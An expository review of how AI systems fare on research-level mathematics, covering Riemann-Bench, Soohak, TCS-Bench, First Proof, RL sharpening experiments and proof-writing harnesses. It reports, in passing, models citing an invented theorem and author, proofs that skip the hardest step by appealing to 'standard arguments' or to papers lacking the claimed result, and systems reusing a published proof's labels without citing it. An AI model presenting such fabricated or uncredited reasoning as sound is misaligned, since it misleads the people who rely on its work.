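For Riemann-Bench, Garre and colleagues asked professors, graduate students and former olympiad medallists with doctorates for problems from their own research, many of which had taken the contributors weeks. Two other experts then solved each problem without seeing the contributor's solution. The models could run Python, search for information and reason without a set limit, and each model attempted every problem in 100 independent runs.

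Seven models scored between 2 and 6 per cent. These are pass@1 figures, the chance that a single run gives the right answer, averaged over the problems. For n runs of which c are correct, the general formula is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With k = 1 this is just c/n. Over 25 problems, 6 per cent amounts to one and a half problems' worth of success. A model could get there by solving one problem every time and another half the time, or by solving all 25 six times in a hundred. The difference matters a lot to the scaling view, because extra attempts help much more in the second case, but the average is the same in both.

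Models of the same generation had near-perfect scores on the AIME, an American contest for school students, and reached gold level at the IMO. Garre and colleagues saw the steep drop in scores on their own problem set as illustrating a "qualitative difference" between competition and research mathematics. In a typical failure they analysed, the model was asked to count a certain kind of algebraic structure built from power series whose exponents may be any real numbers. It replaced the problem's definitions with a theory of "generalized scales" that did not apply, cited an invented theorem by an invented author, and answered 2^299, which was far off.

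That is good evidence that the models of early 2026 were weak in specialised theory. But a low score doesn't show that the problems need a kind of reasoning language models can't do. Garre and colleagues themselves note that the best models scored about 7 per cent on the MATH set of contest problems when it appeared in 2021, and that later models passed 90 per cent.

Later results also make it hard to argue that research-level problems as a class were beyond the reach of better versions of the same systems. Tier 4 was almost completely solved by September 2026, and in October a system solved nine out of ten unpublished research problems in a test called First Proof. These problems differ from those in Riemann-Bench, so the results don't show how the newest models would score on it. Garre and colleagues themselves thought that continued scaling and targeted training could bring meaningful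 progress.

### Soohak and the refusal test

A problem submitted through the main channel entered Soohak's Challenge set only if several large open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) had all failed it. Two of those models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, later scored only 11.3 and 8.0 per cent on the finished set, partly because of the filter. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was not used in the filter, averaged 30.4 per cent over three attempts and solved 44.1 per cent of the problems at least once. The set has 340 problems, 124 of which no model solved. Son and colleagues also gave a sample of 79 prompts to 25 people in five teams, who together solved 50.6 per cent. The participants ranged from olympiad contestants to researchers with doctorates. Most of the models dated from 2025, so their scores were already somewhat out of date when published.

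The second part of Soohak consists of 99 problems that reviewers had rejected because they were ill-posed, with a contradiction, a missing assumption or no unique answer. A model gets credit for a problem only if it identifies the flaw. This skill matters in research, where a conjecture may well be false or badly stated and nobody has checked it in advance.

No model averaged 50 per cent on these problems, and the ranking bore little resemblance to the ranking for solving problems. GLM-5, an open-weight model, came first with 49.5 per cent, although it solved under 10 per cent of the Challenge problems. Gemini 3 Pro, the best solver, scored 41.4 per cent, slightly behind Gemini 3 Flash, which had solved half as many problems. Qwen3-235B caught fewer than 3 per cent of the flaws.

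So a model does not automatically get better at noticing bad questions as it gets better at answering good ones. This is probably because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reinforces correct answers, and a model trained only on solvable problems gets no training signal for recognising that some have no solution. Son and colleagues describe refusal as something developers could optimise for but do not yet address directly. If they are right, a different reward within a known method would fix the weakness, so it gives little support to the view that new ideas are needed. But their results cannot show that this fix works.

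### Proofs that a machine marks

TCS-Bench tests whether models can write whole proofs. Paparas and colleagues, most of them at Google, took theorems from papers presented at three leading conferences between 2020 and 2026 and removed the proofs. The model receives the definitions and earlier results in at most 10,000 tokens and has to prove the theorem without looking anything up. To make a task harder, the researchers hide some of the intermediate lemmas, so the model must discover them itself. At the extreme, it must prove a paper's main theorem from little more than the definitions.

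Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30.3 per cent, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 32.8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Pro scored 68 per cent. Colosseum, an internal Google harness that combines two Gemini models, had the top score of 71 per cent.

A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, marks each attempt by comparing it with the published proof four times, and the attempt passes if at least three of the four verdicts are favourable. This procedure agreed with human experts on more than 90 per cent of 100 test proofs. If it accepted one in ten incorrect proofs and rejected one in ten correct ones, a system with no correct proofs would still score 10 per cent, and a system that was right 76 per cent of the time would score about 71 per cent. Gaps of a few points are therefore weak evidence that one system is better than another.

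The other worry is contamination, which means that a test problem or its solution was in the model's training data, so the model may reproduce the answer instead of deriving it. The original papers in TCS-Bench are public, including their proofs, so a model may have been trained on them even if the test bans internet access.

### First Proof

First Proof deals with both problems by using unpublished questions and human referees. In February 2026 a group of 11 mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, released ten questions from their own work. They had solved each one in about five pages or less, but had not posted the answers online or mentioned them in talks. Most were lemmas from larger papers, and many were too small to publish separately. The group posted encrypted solutions and gave everyone about a week to attempt the questions.

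This first round had no formal marking. Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026) reported that public chatbots had answered two of the ten problems in the organisers' own tests. OpenAI at one stage claimed six solutions with an unreleased model, but a mathematician found a flaw in one. The other five seem to have held up. A majority of assessors accepted six solutions from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary prose.

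It is unclear how much of this the AI did alone. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, OpenAI's models worked alongside mathematicians with expertise in the relevant fields, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired". The Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that the organisers also found some submitted solutions nearly impossible to check.

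For the second round, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians submitted solved but unpublished problems with proofs of up to eight pages.
2. The authors tried the problems on several AI models, using a service that kept no data. None of these models solved any of the ten problems in the final set.
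3. Each competing system had 24 hours and one attempt, with no human help.
4. Two or three experts marked each solution without knowing which system had written it. Thirty referees took part.

A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A real gap in a proof counted as minor if the referee would trust any competent specialist to fix it without a second review, and as major otherwise.

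Four systems took part, and between them they passed on seven of the ten problems. The best was ProofCouncil, a harness by a mainly Swiss and Danish team around GPT-5.5 Pro, with seven. GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt managed five. (The organisers' later figures imply these two counts; Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best system "six or seven".)

The referees' reports are more informative than the totals. One problem came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University, who had settled a question open for almost 50 years by proving that a strip of paper must be at least √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band. His problem for First Proof was a variant with surfaces built from triangles that may stretch or shrink. He expected a good graduate student who knew his paper to solve it fairly quickly, and thought that anyone else might need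 years. Three systems solved it, all by translating his published proof. Two of them reused the paper's labels without citing it. The question was new, so this was not contamination in the usual sense, but knowing the earlier proof removed most of the difficulty.

Another problem asked for which values of p a certain weighted sum of random coin flips reaches its average with probability at least p. The human authors had noticed a link to a known conjecture, which gave them the result for p up to 10^−46. ProofCouncil missed that link but proved the result for p = 1/k and for p = 2/k with k at least 6, and found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees judged the work correct and novel. One system also found a correct proof for a problem about random differential equations that had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks. Its approach differed from theirs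 and impressed the referees.

Abouzaid and colleagues concluded that AI did best on problems that resembled results in the literature, as the new-ideas view predicts. The last two cases fit that view less well because they contain new mathematical ideas, though small ones. The effort a problem took a human was also a poor predictor of its difficulty for AI. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that Larry Guth of MIT had solved in about two weeks of part-time work.

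Many of the failed proofs covered routine steps in great detail but did not justify the hardest one, sometimes appealing instead to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain the claimed result. A marker who checks only final answers would miss this.

The third round, in October 2026, allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and introduced negative marks for wrong solutions. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a solution with an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the underlying models.

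| System | Underlying models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with models from Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, single prompt | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. Siege abstained on five problems, whereas in February the public chatbots confidently wrote proofs for all ten and got two right. MerLean did worse than a plain query to one of the models it was built on, so a harness does not always help. Citations improved but stayed patchy, and First Proof (2026) judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

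ProofCouncil's rise from seven to nine out of ten is weak evidence of improvement, because ten problems is a small sample. If its 16 successes had fallen at random among the 20 problems of the two rounds, the later round would have had nine or more about 29 per cent of the time. The problems also differed between rounds, though the longer limit on proofs suggests that the later ones were no easier. The evidence for improvement is stronger across all three rounds, because public chatbots went from two correct answers in February to seven for GPT-6 Astra in October.

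### Problems with known answers

Every problem in these sets has a solution that someone already knows. Success on them may not carry over to open conjectures, which have no known solution. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of 68 open conjectures. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on a random sample of mathematicians' conjectures, to avoid the bias of judging AI by its publicised successes.

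The benchmarks do not test theory-building at all. Abouzaid and colleagues said in February that their test, First Proof, covered only the last and best-defined stage of research, in which the question and the framework already exist. In June the organisers still had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. A system could therefore get a perfect score on First Proof without any ability to build theory.

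### What made the scores rise

A benchmark score also does not show how the developer improved the system. ProofCouncil changed its underlying models between June and October, so its gain could have come from the models, the harness or both. The comparison is simpler for OpenAI's models, which answered from a single prompt in both rounds. They went from five correct solutions to seven while the cost of a full run fell from $117 to $36, so higher spending during the test cannot explain the gain. It presumably came from how OpenAI built and trained the newer model, but either a larger training run or a new training method could have produced it. The result therefore does not settle whether progress needs more scale or new ideas. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to train the same base model in different ways and compare the resulting abilities.

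## Training experiments on whether models gain new abilities

Researchers can download an open-weight base model, train it further and test both versions on the same problems. Since 2025 they have run many such experiments to test whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model new abilities, or only makes it do more often what its base model already did occasionally. The new-ideas view predicts the second possibility, which researchers call sharpening.

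### How a base model can overtake its trained version

The usual test compares pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts, at small and large values of k. Suppose a test has just two problems, A and B, and the two versions of a model have these chances of success per attempt:

| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
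| Trained model | 80% | 0.01% | 40% | 51% |

Training made the model four times as likely to solve problem A but only a hundredth as likely to solve problem B. With a single attempt at each, the trained model does much better overall. After 256 attempts, both versions have almost certainly solved A, but the base model has a 92 per cent chance of having solved B, compared with less than 3 per cent for the trained model.

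Pass@k at large k is therefore only a rough measure of a model's range, because the trained model can still solve B but needs about 10,000 attempts on average.

### The evidence for sharpening

According to Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026), the developers of GRPO, now a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models, first noticed this pattern in their own work in 2024. The first systematic study was *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by a group led by researchers at Tsinghua University. It compared Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and a Llama model (8 billion) with versions that other developers had trained by reinforcement learning on school and contest problems.

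On all six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

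Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves, on 2,000 problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became nearly three times as reliable on a single attempt, but the share of problems it could solve at all fell by about five points. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results to GRPO at the first checkpoint, with pass@256 between 67.0 and 69.7 per cent.

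Guessing does not seem to explain the base model's advantage. It was a possible explanation on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the AIME problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. These numbers are small, but the base model also caught up on programming tasks, where guessing almost never works because a solution has to pass every test.

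A stronger claim in the same study is that all the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model. The evidence for it is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a given model. For a text of T tokens it is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ)),

where P(yₜ) is the probability the model gives to token t after the tokens before it. The base model gave low perplexity to the trained model's answers on two AIME problems, which means that it found them fairly predictable.

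But an average over all tokens can hide the few that matter. A text of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a perplexity of 1.11. If ten of those tokens instead had probability 0.001, the perplexity would rise only to 1.19, yet the base model would pick all ten about once in 10^30 attempts. Low perplexity is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning was already within the base model's abilities. The improbable tokens don't prove that the reasoning was new either, because the base model might express the same idea in other words.

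### Why the hardest problems give no training signal

The way GRPO works explains much of this. For each problem the model makes a group of attempts, and attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The algorithm then computes an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model.

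If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, all eight attempts in a group will fail 92 per cent of the time. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, all eight will fail more than 99.9 per cent of the time. So the algorithm gets most of its signal from problems that the model can already solve fairly often. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of training attempts per problem from 8 to 32, the trained model did slightly better when tested with many attempts per problem, but the base model still overtook it.

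Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to make the hardest problems usable. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The model attempts each problem 256 times, which shows which problems are just inside or just outside its range.
2. A teacher supplies worked reasoning for 20 of these borderline problems, and the model trains on it directly.
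3. The model then practises by ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

After three rounds on five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it was 0.5 points lower than for the base models.

This shows that a few worked examples can raise the model's ceiling. But it doesn't show that reinforcement learning raised it alone, because the teacher supplied reasoning that the model had failed to find. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning, raises a small model's scores at every k they tried. An open research problem may have no teacher who knows the answer, so the method would then depend on whether guidance on solved problems carries over to unsolved ones.

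The other reply is that longer, carefully controlled training can expand a model's range. Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025) for this view. *ProRL* reported that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand that range. In the Tsinghua experiment, by contrast, pass@256 kept falling as training went on. The longest run was 450 steps, so the experiment does not rule out that a different training recipe would do better over a longer period.

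### What the trained model adds

An experiment from October 2026 complicates the view that a model's abilities have a fixed ceiling. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They then built a hybrid of the base model and the trained model. The base model generates each token unless the two models' top-ranked tokens differ, which happens at about 4 per cent of positions. At those positions, the hybrid uses the trained model's top-ranked token.

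| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The first two columns of results repeat the earlier finding, with the trained model far ahead at one attempt and level with its base at 256. The hybrid keeps nearly all of the gain on a single attempt and does better than the trained model at 256. (Its lead over the base model at 256 could be chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero.)

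The trained model had evidently learned something useful that its own score at large k does not reflect. One likely reason is that its answers became less varied. In 16 answers to the same problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, while the trained model produced only 3.2. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that this loss of variety causes the lower score, or that reinforcement learning creates reasoning the base model could never produce.

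They also tested simpler explanations of the gain. The trained model usually starts with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35 per cent of the improvement. The trained model also often writes "Wait", usually before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points cut its accuracy from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent. Writing "Wait" helps only in the right place, so the training did more than teach the model a verbal habit. Choosing where to write it is a modest ability compared with inventing a technique, but it is related to the "nose" that Gowers found missing in language models.

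### Combining skills

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as new. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that sharpening a model's existing skills can let it solve problems it previously failed to solve. Suppose a problem needs five independent steps, and a model gets each right 30 per cent of the time. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.0024. If training raises each step to 70 per cent, the probability becomes 0.7^5, or about 0.17, roughly 70 times higher.

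One study used invented puzzles based on four algebraic systems, each with a rule for combining two elements. Researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Success rates on the chains followed the product of the single-step success rates fairly closely, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

Wang and colleagues treat a problem as outside a model's range if all 128 attempts fail, so they count these gains as new abilities. But with a success rate of 0.0024, the base model has about a 27 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and a 91 per cent chance in 1,000. A test with 1,000 attempts would therefore usually show that the base model already had the ability. The two groups could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether training had created a new ability.

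Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested more directly whether a model can learn to combine skills. Their skills were functions that transform a string of text. If f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter, f(g(x)) requires the model to double the last letter and then reverse the result. The model first learned the separate functions, then practised combinations by reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that it had learned a new skill, and found that this skill transferred to a different task without practice on combinations in that task, as long as the model already had the separate skills it needed. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had neither effect.

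*Select and Improve* (June 2026) has a less favourable result, from experiments on chains of small problems over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. When the earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning brought large improvements on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples it brought none, even though the model had mastered the individual parts. This may be because failed attempts provide no training signal, so reinforcement learning can't strengthen a model's ability to combine two skills unless the model already does so occasionally by chance.

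*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but practice on separate skills did not reliably produce the ability to combine them. Proof writing is one of its examples of a combined task, because a proof needs the right lemmas in the right order. Training on single steps was enough for Wang's chains, perhaps because a model only has to repeat one kind of operation and never has to choose which skill comes next.

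If this is right, a laboratory that trains only on short exercises should expect weak proofs, while one that trains on whole proofs could get combinations that no single exercise contained. Neither approach needs a new kind of AI. The experiments provide much less evidence about proofs that need a concept absent from all the training problems.

### OMEGA and changes of strategy

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these kinds of difficulty. They wrote 40 templates, in areas such as algebra, geometry and combinatorics, that a program can use to generate any number of problems with known answers. They then trained Qwen models on some problems and tested them on others that differed in one of three ways.

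| Type of test | Example of a training problem | Example of a test problem | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: a harder case | Count the rectangles in an octagon | Count the rectangles in a 12-sided figure | Clear improvement |
| Compositional: skills combined | Find common factors of whole numbers; find roots of polynomials | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials | Limited improvement |
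| Transformative: a new strategy | Count words by going through cases | Count words by subtracting the forbidden ones | Little or no improvement |

The last type is the closest to what supporters of the new-ideas view have in mind. In the training problem, the model counts five-letter words made from three c's, two a's and two t's, by considering each possible number of c's. The test problem asks for the number of words of length n from the letters a, b and c, with at most n − 1 copies of each. Case analysis gets longer as n grows, but there is a short solution. Without the limit there are 3^n words, and only the three that repeat one letter n times break it, so the answer is 3^n − 3.

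However, case analysis earns full reward on the first problem, so training on that problem does not push a model towards the second method. OMEGA thus shows that narrow practice does not produce a change of strategy. It is weaker evidence about a model trained on thousands of kinds of problem, including some that reward counting by subtraction. The weak result on combined skills is limited in a similar way, because Sun and colleagues trained the models on each skill separately, while Yuan and colleagues trained on combinations.

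Sun and colleagues also tested leading models of the time without extra training, and their accuracy fell almost to zero as the problems grew more complex. Some models found the right answer early and then abandoned it while checking. Others skipped tedious calculations they could have done correctly.

### Earlier tests with altered problems

These results resemble two widely discussed studies from Apple. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) changed the names and numbers in school word problems and found that models made more mistakes, especially when the problem also included an irrelevant sentence. Many people took this as evidence that models match patterns rather than reason. Sun and colleagues rate these problems as low in complexity in their comparison of datasets.

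*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs one at a time, and reported that the models' accuracy collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size. Critics replied that the test partly measured how long an answer the models could write. A tower of n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767, and a complete list would exceed the models' output limits. They also pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

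Both studies showed that contest scores had overstated how robust the models of 2024 and early 2025 were, but the studies are poor guides to the models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered seven of ten unpublished research questions from a single prompt, which it can hardly have done by filling new numbers into memorised solutions. However, that result doesn't show how the newest models handle an irrelevant sentence in a problem or a very long puzzle.

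### Training on research problems

Almost all of these experiments used contest problems or artificial puzzles, partly because there was no large public set of research problems to train on. In *ResearchMath-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to build one. One agent read 1,233 papers, problem lists and web pages and extracted the open questions. A second added missing definitions and searched later papers for solutions to the questions. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 14,056 problems, of which about 59 per cent were still open and 8 per cent were fully solved.

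Son and colleagues could not use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because most of the problems have no known answer. Instead, they had two open-weight models write 220,000 attempted solutions, removed those that gave up or cited sources that looked invented, and trained three smaller models to imitate a selection of the rest. Two AI judges rated about 4 per cent of a sample of the attempts as correct.

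Even so, average scores on graduate and research-level benchmarks rose by 2.1 percentage points. Of two existing training sets, made up mostly of problems with checkable answers, one left the scores unchanged and the other lowered them by 0.5 points. Son and colleagues suggest that the attempts helped because they covered a wider range of mathematical content and reasoning.

The gain is small and from a low starting point, with the best of the three models going from 8.8 to 10.6 per cent. On individual benchmarks, scores sometimes varied as much between repeated runs as they improved. These benchmarks checked only final answers. On a separate proof test, however, adding the research problems to one of the existing sets raised scores by 5.7 points compared with using an equal amount of data from that set alone.

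The result bears on one explanation of why research is hard for AI, which is that practice material is scarce. Agents can evidently collect research questions in bulk, but they cannot provide reliable checks on the answers at that scale. No one has tested whether reinforcement learning on these problems would help more, and it would need either formal proofs or a very good automatic reviewer.

### Why frontier models may differ

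Most of the models in these experiments had between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and their training was brief, with only 100 steps in Wang's. Zhang and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens and Yue and colleagues to 16,384, while a research agent may work for days. The models also got a single verdict on each attempt and could not revise their work after criticism. Yue and colleagues say this last restriction may have caused the ceiling they found.

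Some evidence suggests that size alone does not remove the ceiling. In their conference slides, Yue and colleagues extended the comparison to a model with 72 billion parameters and, in a preliminary experiment, to Magistral Medium, which they described as near the frontier in reasoning. They found the same pattern. Mistral AI had trained Magistral Medium from an earlier model by reinforcement learning alone, so that comparison isolated the effect of reinforcement learning unusually well. But Magistral Medium dates from June 2025, and outsiders cannot repeat the test on a newer system such as GPT-6 Astra without access to its base model.

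Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to reinforcement learning in the open-source community. They do not present their result as an argument against scale, and they list larger models, more varied problems and more computing power among the possible ways past the ceiling.

The measurements also become less useful as problems get harder and successes get rarer. Training that raised a model's chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in 100 would look like a new ability in a test with 1,024 attempts, but like sharpening an existing one in a test with ten million. In both cases, the training would have made it practical to solve a problem that wasn't practical to solve before.

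Laboratories can also change the base model. Yue and colleagues suggest adding more varied reasoning earlier in training, before reinforcement learning, and their distillation result shows that this can widen a model's range. The ceiling they found applies to a model trained from one particular base, so it would not by itself stop a laboratory from making progress by improving its base models.

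## Effects of computing time and of the software around the model

People can also get better results from a trained model without training it further, by letting it work for longer or by improving the software around it (the harness). Supporters of the two views disagree about whether this can let a model solve problems it had no chance of solving before.

### From one loop to a group of agents

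Rethlas runs a commercial model as two agents, a writer and a checker. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, gave the writer a set of "skills", which are short instruction files based on what mathematicians do when they attack a hard problem. The writer chooses among them as it goes, but a run typically looks like this:

1. The writer looks for relevant theorems with a search engine that covers millions of statements from mathematical papers.
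2. It works through small examples and looks for counterexamples, to see whether the claim is likely to be true.
3. It draws up several plans for splitting the problem into lemmas, and tries to prove the lemmas.
4. If every plan fails, it looks for an obstacle that the failures have in common and makes new plans.
5. The checker reviews the draft, and the loop repeats until the draft passes.

The writer keeps notes on failed approaches to avoid repeating them. According to Liu, the harness also blocks literature search in every other round, to make the model reason independently.

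Rethlas follows one line of reasoning at a time, and several copies cannot safely edit the same draft. Danus, from the same group, gets around this by breaking the draft into pieces. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Danus*, describe the procedure:

1. A main agent assigns directions to between three and nine workers, some of which try to prove the statement while others try to refute it.
2. Each worker is a Rethlas writer that submits one small claim at a time, with a proof.
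3. A fresh copy of the checker accepts or rejects the claim. Accepted claims go into a shared "fact graph", which records the earlier facts that each proof uses.
4. Any worker can then use an accepted fact without going through its proof again.
5. Every hour or two the main agent reviews progress, asks a stronger model for advice and reassigns the workers.
6. The run ends when the original statement, or its negation, is in the graph.

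If a fact turns out to be wrong, the system deletes it along with everything that depends on it. The main agent cannot add facts, so its mathematical mistakes stay out of the graph. OpenAI also used a large number of agents for its September result on the Navier–Stokes equations.

Pharos is a version of Danus rebuilt for stronger models, mainly GPT-6 Astra. Danus workers spent about ten minutes on each small fact, whereas Pharos workers spend one to two hours on harder ones. Pharos drops the outside adviser, and its main agent keeps a running list of possible routes to a proof and what has blocked each one. Liu reports that Danus held stronger models back. So part of a harness compensates for a particular model's weaknesses, and that part may be unnecessary for the next model.

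### The same models with and without a harness

Liu collected cases in which a model failed in its ordinary web interface but a model of the same generation succeeded in one of these systems.

| Problem | In the web interface | In a research harness |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugacy in algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | Rethlas with GPT-5.5: correct proof in 44 minutes |
| Roots of matroid polynomials | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: unfinished | Rethlas with GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample in 5 hours |
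| Manin constant conjecture | GPT-6 Astra: needed many rounds of human guidance | Rethlas with GPT-6 Astra and a stricter checker: correct proof without help |
| Tangent classes of matroids | GPT-5.5 Pro: no solution | Danus with GPT-5.5: solved in about 5 days |
| Hartshorne conjecture, new proof | GPT-6 Astra Pro: no solution, even with expert guidance | Pharos with GPT-6 Astra: solved in 20 hours |

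The 44-minute proof answered a question about algebraic groups, which are groups defined by polynomial equations. The question was whether two subgroups of a certain simple kind must already be conjugate (equivalent under the group's own symmetries) if they become conjugate when a larger number system is allowed. Experts knew the answer was yes in some easier cases. Rethlas first looked for a counterexample, then switched to looking for a proof after a small example failed to provide one. It dropped a plan with seven lemmas because one step might contain a gap, and completed another with five.

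The proof's one flaw was that it cited a survey whose version of a theorem left out the part the proof required. The agent used the survey because it could not open the copyrighted book containing the theorem it needed. Ju and colleagues also note that the web version of GPT-5.5 Pro is an agentic system. The comparison was therefore between a general harness and a mathematical one, rather than between a harness and none.

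The second case shows a limit. The task was to prove or disprove that all roots of certain polynomials are negative real numbers, and Rethlas found a counterexample. The human authors then turned the counterexample's construction into a general method, which also refuted a second well-known conjecture about the same polynomials. Rethlas had not generalised the construction or noticed that it was relevant to the second conjecture.

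In the Danus case, the mathematician who had solved the problem held back his paper until the systems had tried it, so they had no published solution to draw on. Matroids generalise independence among vectors, and the task was to construct for every matroid an object that geometry provides only for some. Rethlas failed three times, partly because it confused closely related notions. Danus succeeded using the same models as Rethlas for its workers and checker. It first solved only a weaker version, with fractions in place of whole numbers, and produced the full version after human experts pointed this out. The experts also found a true lemma whose proof was incomplete.

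Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between Rethlas and Danus to how Danus organises its agents. But Danus also used far more computing. Seven workers were active for about 50 hours, while a typical Rethlas run takes one to five hours. Danus also consulted GPT-5.5 Pro 13 times and used Claude Opus 4.8 as its main agent. To separate the effects of organisation and computing, someone would have to run Rethlas with the same total amount of computing.

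### The Hartshorne case

The last row of the table concerns a new proof of a known result, the Miyaoka–Mori criterion. The criterion gives a numerical condition on a curve in a smooth projective variety (a well-behaved shape defined by polynomial equations). If the condition holds, every point of the original curve lies on a rational curve, meaning one that can be traced with ratios of polynomials in a single variable. The classical proof goes through number systems in which adding 1 to itself p times gives 0, for some prime p, because these have a useful map, called Frobenius, that ordinary numbers lack.

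Guo and Xie (2026), in *Constructing Rational Curves via Jets on Projective Varieties with Non-Nef Canonical Bundle*, present the proof obtained with Pharos, which avoids the detour. It uses jets, which are power series cut off after the k-th term. In outline:

1. A calculation on the space of all jets along the curve produces the factor 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which grows without limit as k increases.
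2. For large enough k, this growth forces the high-order coefficients of some family of jets to be zero, leaving polynomials of low degree.
3. Substituting such a polynomial into the equations of the variety gives another polynomial, of degree below k. The definition of a jet makes all its terms up to order k vanish, so it is zero everywhere.
4. The polynomial therefore stays inside the variety and traces a rational curve.

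The same sum appears in earlier work that used jets to rule out certain curves, and the second step resembles an existing argument about foliations, which divide a space into layers. But using jets in this way to construct rational curves appears to be a new connection. If so, it would count as a new mathematical idea, even though the theorem was old.

Mathematicians had tried GPT-6 Astra Pro on the problem, guiding it over many rounds. Pharos found the proof in 19 hours and 57 minutes without human intervention. It established 273 facts along seven main routes, and the final proof combines two of the routes and uses only four of the facts. When experts supplied hints at the start, Pharos found the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes, about 40 per cent less time.

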